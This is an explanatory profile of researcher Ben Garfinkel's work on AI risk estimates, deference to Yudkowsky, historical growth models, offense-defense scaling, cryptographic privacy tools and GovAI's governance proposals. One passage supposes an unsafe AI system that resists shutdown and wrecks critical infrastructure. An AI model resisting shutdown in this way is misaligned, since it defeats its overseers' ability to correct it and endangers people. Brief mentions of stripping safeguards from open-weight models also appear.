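Garfinkel thinks people would probably become less worried about the risk from AI if they could study it much more thoroughly. He gave the example of a person who hears that bees are dying and at first finds the idea that this threatens humanity absurd. Then the person learns that bees pollinate crops and are dying at an alarming rate, and starts to worry. The worry fades later, when the person learns that most food does not depend on bees. Someone who stops learning before that point has, by bad luck, come across mostly the alarming facts. Garfinkel believes that people concerned with existential risk similarly came to see climate change and nuclear war as less likely to end civilisation after looking into them.

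Garfinkel's Forum post explains why someone can coherently expect reassurance without lowering their estimate now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology leads to catastrophe by default, and that perfect clarity would move this estimate to either 0% or 100%. They should expect a 90% chance that it would fall to 0% and a 10% chance that it would rise to 100%, which averages to 10%, so 10% is the right estimate until they have that clarity. Garfinkel concluded that the community may worry about AI more than other risks mostly because AI is so hard to analyse, and that it can still be rational to do so. Climate scientists can use tested models and records of past temperature changes, while people who study misaligned AI have loose analogies, abstract arguments, present-day systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and the single case of human evolution.

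In the automatic transcript of Hear This Idea, Garfinkel predicts that hindsight will show the risk to be "a lot higher" than people in the community tend to think. He must have said or meant "lower", because he goes on to say that more scrutiny would tend to make people less worried. He puts the chance that the arguments turn out to be very strong at perhaps 10%.

So far the estimates have not followed the pattern he describes. He raised his own after 2020, and Carlsmith raised his after writing one of the most careful studies of the question. This does not refute the prediction, because neither man was close to full clarity. But the comparison with climate change and nuclear war may be misleading, because the basic workings of those dangers stayed much the same while people studied them, whereas AI systems kept becoming more capable.

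### Why he puts safety first

Garfinkel thinks some structural harms are more likely than a catastrophe from unsafe AI, but he gives the catastrophe higher priority because whether it happens seems to depend on what people do. He describes two stable outcomes. In one, developers can reliably tell whether a system would do something catastrophic and release only those that wouldn't, or they release a bad one but many other AI systems help contain it. In the other, someone releases a system they wrongly believe is safe, and it resists being shut down, wrecks critical infrastructure or kills everyone. Simple things could affect which outcome happens, such as how many people work on safety and auditing, and how much time they have before a product comes out.

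He has no comparable account of how anyone could stop authoritarianism from spreading over the centuries, or competition from shaping AI in morally bad ways. The priority he gives to safety therefore depends on how much more effective safety work is at reducing risk. If a structural harm has a 12% chance and an AI catastrophe a 3% chance, and the two would be equally bad, safety work has to remove at least four times as large a share of its risk as work on the structural harm would to be the better choice. Garfinkel has not tried to measure this difference, and he called his account speculative. He thought it most likely that whether things go well or badly is already settled, whatever people do.

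### Deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky began to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and that the most people could hope for was to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought this frightened many people who had not examined Yudkowsky's reasons. He wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to warn against deference, or adopting a view because of who holds it. He argued that if people greatly overestimate the risk, they may neglect other dangers, suffer needless anxiety and make the community look like a cult.

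His evidence was Yudkowsky's record, and Garfinkel considered two of the examples fairly clear-cut. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly by 2010 and lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called the other examples more disputable. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a few programmers with little computing power to set off a sudden, very rapid increase in AI capability. Hanson emphasized computing power and data, and his view has held up better. In the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, when, in Garfinkel's view, the arguments still had crucial gaps. Garfinkel inferred that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions too confidently, and that people should give his estimates no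 more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

Garfinkel described the examples as "cherry-picked", and critics used this against him. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that most other experts have cleaner records only because they never made large claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who does original work. Ngo argued that judging people by their errors rewards those who say little or repeat the consensus. He thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that by this measure Yudkowsky had done better than almost anyone, since the effective altruism community had spent a decade moving towards his views.

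Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that exact probabilities matter a lot to people who have to spend money now. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000, whereas at 50% it makes a difference in half of them. Ngo responded that a funder should divide resources among several coherent worldviews rather than plug one person's probability into such a calculation. Shah pointed out that the funder would still have to decide how much to give Yudkowsky's view, which was the question Garfinkel had raised.

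In reflections he posted under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded part of the criticism. He had not explained how he chose his examples, which he remembered from reading old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier. He had also done little to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against his originality, so the essay did not properly support its main claim. But he rejected a comparison between the nanotechnology prediction and a bad high-school essay, because very few people that age found an organisation and devote years to such a belief. He also denied that being first to an idea makes someone a reliable judge of it. He argued that the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and that people who adopt an idea early may have done so by believing more than the evidence supported.

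Yudkowsky had been very confident before that a world-changing technology was about to arrive, and he had been wrong. That is a good reason to ask for the argument behind his near-certainty before accepting it, although a selection of errors cannot show how often he is wrong or whether other forecasters would have done better. Garfinkel did not claim that his own record was better, and his own estimate of the same risk had risen severalfold in about two years.

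## What has his research found about growth, conflict and AI policy?

People who expect AI to transform the world soon often appeal to economic history. Growth is much faster now than when people lived by hunting and gathering, and if it was speeding up all along, another great acceleration would be less surprising. Garfinkel examined this argument in a hobby project, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He concluded that the historical record gives it very little support, mostly because nobody knows much about growth before modern times.

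### Hyperbolic growth

Garfinkel tested the hypothesis that growth was hyperbolic, meaning that its percentage rate rose as the economy got larger. The economist Michael Kremer made this claim in 1993 about the period from the start of farming to the twentieth century. If Y is the world's total output, t is time and a is a positive constant, the equation is:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b), with b above 0

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b were 0, the rate would be constant and the economy would grow exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate. With b above 0, a larger economy grows at a higher rate. In Kremer's version b is 1, so doubling the economy's size doubles its growth rate.

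Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a definite date, whereas exponential growth never does. Starting from output Y₀, the solution is Y = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b). Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(abY₀^b), because the bracket has then shrunk to zero. Suppose b is 1 and output first takes 1,000 years to double. The next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. No real economy can do this, but growth could become extremely fast before something stopped it. If Kremer's trend had continued without a pause, it would have reached infinity early in the twenty-first century.

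Garfinkel's main objection is that most of the early data are close to guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies that use radiocarbon dates to estimate past populations, and the datasets with the best evidence fitted the hypothesis slightly badly. When he fitted the same kind of equation to population estimates up to 1700, b came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes ordinary exponential growth. He did not rely on this result, because bad data can neither establish nor refute a trend.

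He also doubts Kremer's explanation, in which more people have more ideas, which raise output and so support more people. Judging from his reading, new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets seem to have mattered more than better machines in China between about AD 200 and 1800. Garfinkel leans towards a different account, in which the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change from a slow-growing economy to a fast-growing one. Most prominent economic historians seem to favour some version of this. The change began in Britain, while China, with roughly 30 times as many people, made little technological progress. Early economies also got nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals, and fossil fuels removed that limit.

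Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in a comment on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to use, but noted that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration, and that the more reliable data after 1500 show growth speeding up. He thought a single equation with random variation was simpler than separate eras, each with its own growth rate. Garfinkel had listed seven ways farming economies differed from modern ones, and Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden change harder to explain, because all seven would have had to change at about the same time. Garfinkel answered that they apparently did, and that one change may have set off others.

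David Roodman, who had modelled long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, objected that Garfinkel often tested whether b equals 1, when any value above 0 leads to infinity. Roodman's own estimate was about 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Roodman had also added random shocks to the equation, and in about a quarter of runs starting in 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1. A hyperbolic trend can therefore involve a lot of chance, which weakens the objection that the Industrial Revolution was too accidental to be part of one. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which also defends the hypothesis, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit.

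The two sides disagree more about the past than about the future. Garfinkel wrote that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, a natural estimate of the chance that it will jump at least once more is above 50%. He added that whichever view we prefer, we should "make sure to have our seatbelts buckled". His estimate doesn't cover when the jump would come, so it is little help in judging whether AI will cause one this century. That depends much more on what AI can do than on the size of ancient populations.

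Garfinkel (2023) returns to the historical comparison in a handbook chapter, *The impact of artificial intelligence*. He argues that AI is becoming a general purpose technology, like electricity, and that such technologies usually change economies, armies and politics gradually and unevenly. He thinks that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields, the closest precedents are the farming and industrial revolutions.

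OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest machine-learning projects was doubling about every three months, and took this as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel (2018) pointed out that the same figures could be a reason to expect slower progress, because each unit of computing power had achieved less than people thought and such rapid growth would be hard to sustain.

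### Attack and defense

AI may let states and criminals do much more of what they already do, such as searching software for flaws. If attackers and defenders both gain this ability, it is not obvious which side benefits. Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, tried to work this out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019).

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Scholars often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go around it. Germany went around the Maginot Line in 1940 by invading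 France through Belgium. France had not extended the line that far, partly because of the cost. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have been better placed to defend itself.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in software. An attacker wants "zero days", which are flaws the defender does not know about. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. The two sides search independently, and no new flaws appear. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker will have A × (N − D)/N zero days on average.

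Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find a share e of them. The attacker finds 100e flaws and the defender misses a share 1 − e of those, so only the attacker knows about 100e(1 − e) flaws. The last column of the table shows the result if the attacker puts in twice as much effort as the defender.

| Share the defender finds | Zero days, equal effort | Zero days, attacker makes twice the effort |
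|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |

At first, more searching helps the attacker, because each side finds only a few flaws, mostly different ones. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all the flaws. In the model, even a defender who spends half as much as the attacker eventually becomes fairly safe.

This does not happen in every kind of conflict. When ships defend themselves against missiles, each interceptor has some chance of missing, so with ten times as many missiles and interceptors, ten times as many missiles get through. Adding interceptors could eventually create a complete shield, but only if they did not get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe were unsure. They also declined to say whether easier attacks make war more likely, which scholars still dispute.

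They thought that automatic tools for finding software flaws could help either side in the short run. Greater effort would favour attackers at first, but two sides using similar tools would tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. In the long run, defenders would win if their tools could find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

By late 2026 AI was finding flaws so fast that patching them had become a problem. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws AI had discovered, and that hurried patches can themselves cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. The model leaves out patching, because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has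 found it. In practice someone has to write, test and install a repair, and an attacker can use the flaw in the meantime. The relevant figure is therefore the share of flaws that defenders have fixed. A defender who has found 90% of them but fixed only half is still in the worst row of the table. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the world's software, so it is hard to tell whether better tools currently help attackers or defenders more.

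### Checking facts without seeing the data

Defending against attacks often means watching people, and Garfinkel has also studied how much privacy people have to give up for this. In a 2020 essay, *The Case for Privacy Optimism*, he wrote that people have lost privacy from institutions but gained privacy from family and neighbours as they have moved out of crowded homes and villages. He hoped that new technology could restore some privacy from institutions. His report *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (2021) explains the methods that might make this possible.

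One of them, secure multiparty computation, lets people calculate something from their combined data without revealing that data to each other. Three colleagues could use it to find their average salary. Each splits their salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers they hold and announces the result. The sum of the three results is the total of the salaries, and dividing it by three gives the average, but no one has learned what any other person earns. A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A person could prove that an official document shows them to be over 18 without disclosing their date of birth.

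Such methods might let police search for a suspect without reading everyone's records, or let countries check that a rival is keeping to a treaty without learning the rival's secrets. Garfinkel also co-wrote a paper on applying them to AI governance. For example, they could let an outside examiner test a company's AI model without getting a copy of it or showing the company the test questions.

However, a mathematical proof about data does not show that the data are true. If one colleague lies about their salary, the average will be wrong and nobody will notice. A country could prove that its records comply with a treaty while leaving a secret laboratory out of them. Inspectors would still need some way to check that the records match what the country is doing.

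### From hesitation to proposals

In 2018, an audience member in London asked Garfinkel which policies governments should adopt in response to AI safety concerns. He was unwilling to recommend anything very concrete, but he favoured more expertise in government and more contact between officials and companies. He thought most of the decisions governments were then making about AI were not especially critical.

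That year he also co-wrote, with many others, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned that AI could make attacks cheaper and easier to carry out on a large scale. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose many authors included several of his colleagues, called for work on how to organise and fund outside audits of AI systems.

By 2023 he was co-authoring much more specific proposals. He and several other researchers surveyed experts on what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average the respondents agreed with all 50 proposed practices. For example, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities,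 allow outside audits, restrict how people use their models, and have people try to make the models misbehave. The researchers chose whom to invite and nearly half did not answer, so the figures cannot represent the whole field. Agreeing that audits are good is also easier than agreeing on who should carry them out and what should happen when a company fails one.

Garfinkel also co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), a paper led by researchers at Google DeepMind that covers testing in more detail. It recommends that developers test whether a model could do something very harmful, such as carry out serious cyberattacks, and whether it tends to use its abilities in harmful ways. They would then use the results to decide whether to continue training the model and whether to release it.

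*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which Garfinkel also wrote with many co-authors, argues that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot undo the release. The paper accepts that open release has helped research and spread the benefits of AI, but for these models it suggests alternatives such as giving selected researchers access.

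Companies have continued to publish weights, including those of large models that Mistral and Amazon released in late 2026, although the strongest models remained closed. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), from The Rundown AI, reported that Amazon's model passed 65% of the tasks on the company's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. In November, according to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese open models in federal contract work and wanted the United States to build more of its own. These measures would reduce dependence on China, but they would not stop anyone from removing the safeguards of an American model.

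*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which Garfinkel wrote with colleagues at GovAI and elsewhere, proposes that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. In these frameworks, companies promise to take certain precautions as their models become more dangerous, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they keep those promises. A review could catch lapses and give the public more reason to trust the company, but it would also cost money and might expose secrets. The paper therefore sets out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for matters such as who conducts the review and how much of it to publish.

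In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. In December Reuters reported that six large companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are voluntary, and Congress has not passed any of the major bills that would regulate the most advanced AI. A reviewer who finds that a company has broken its commitment may therefore be able to publish the finding, but cannot force the company to comply.

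These papers show a change since 2018, though Garfinkel may not agree with every recommendation in them and has kept some of his earlier caution. *From Principles to Rules*, another GovAI paper he co-wrote, suggests that governments begin with broad requirements, watch closely how companies meet them, and write more detailed rules as they learn what works. Governments can follow this advice before anyone knows exactly which rules would be best.

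### Running GovAI

On Hear This Idea in 2023, Garfinkel said that a fairly small number of governments, companies and other institutions will probably make most of the decisions that determine whether AI goes well. He thinks the field of AI governance is there to help these institutions, either by answering questions they face now or by making them better able to answer such questions later. The second approach includes training people the institutions can hire or consult, and he thought the field had mostly done this kind of work so far.

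He believed both were badly needed. He was confident that fewer than ten people in the world understood how American regulation works in practice and had also thought hard about the risks of AGI. He had asked many people whether any US authority could already stop a company from training a dangerous model, and often got a blank look. Connor, a GovAI fellow with a background in philosophy, had been working on the question for two months, and Garfinkel thought Connor might now understand it better than anyone else.

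Some questions are hard to answer even with plenty of research. Garfinkel's example was whether making it harder for large AI companies to buy smaller ones would be good. Mergers might speed up AI by concentrating resources, or slow it down by reducing competition. They would also leave fewer companies that might do something reckless. Even if someone could work out the effect on speed, it is not obvious whether slower progress in the United States would make the world safer.

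GovAI has grown quickly under Garfinkel's leadership. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. It moved its British office from Oxford to London and ran its first fellowship in Washington. Its three-month fellowships drew 18,000 applications, up from 9,700 in 2024. The report gives the number of fellows as 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in a later chapter.

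Its research has become more practical too. One GovAI study found that the total cost of building data centres is about the same in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Another, by Luca Righetti, estimated how AI might affect bioterrorism. In his scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or a related subject to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1%. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the study gave similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain.

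GovAI also advises governments and companies directly. Its researcher Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, and other staff commented on companies' safety frameworks. GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. This suggests the programme helps fill the shortage Garfinkel described, although some fellows would probably have found such jobs anyway. It is much harder to find out whether the institutions that hire them make better decisions as a result.
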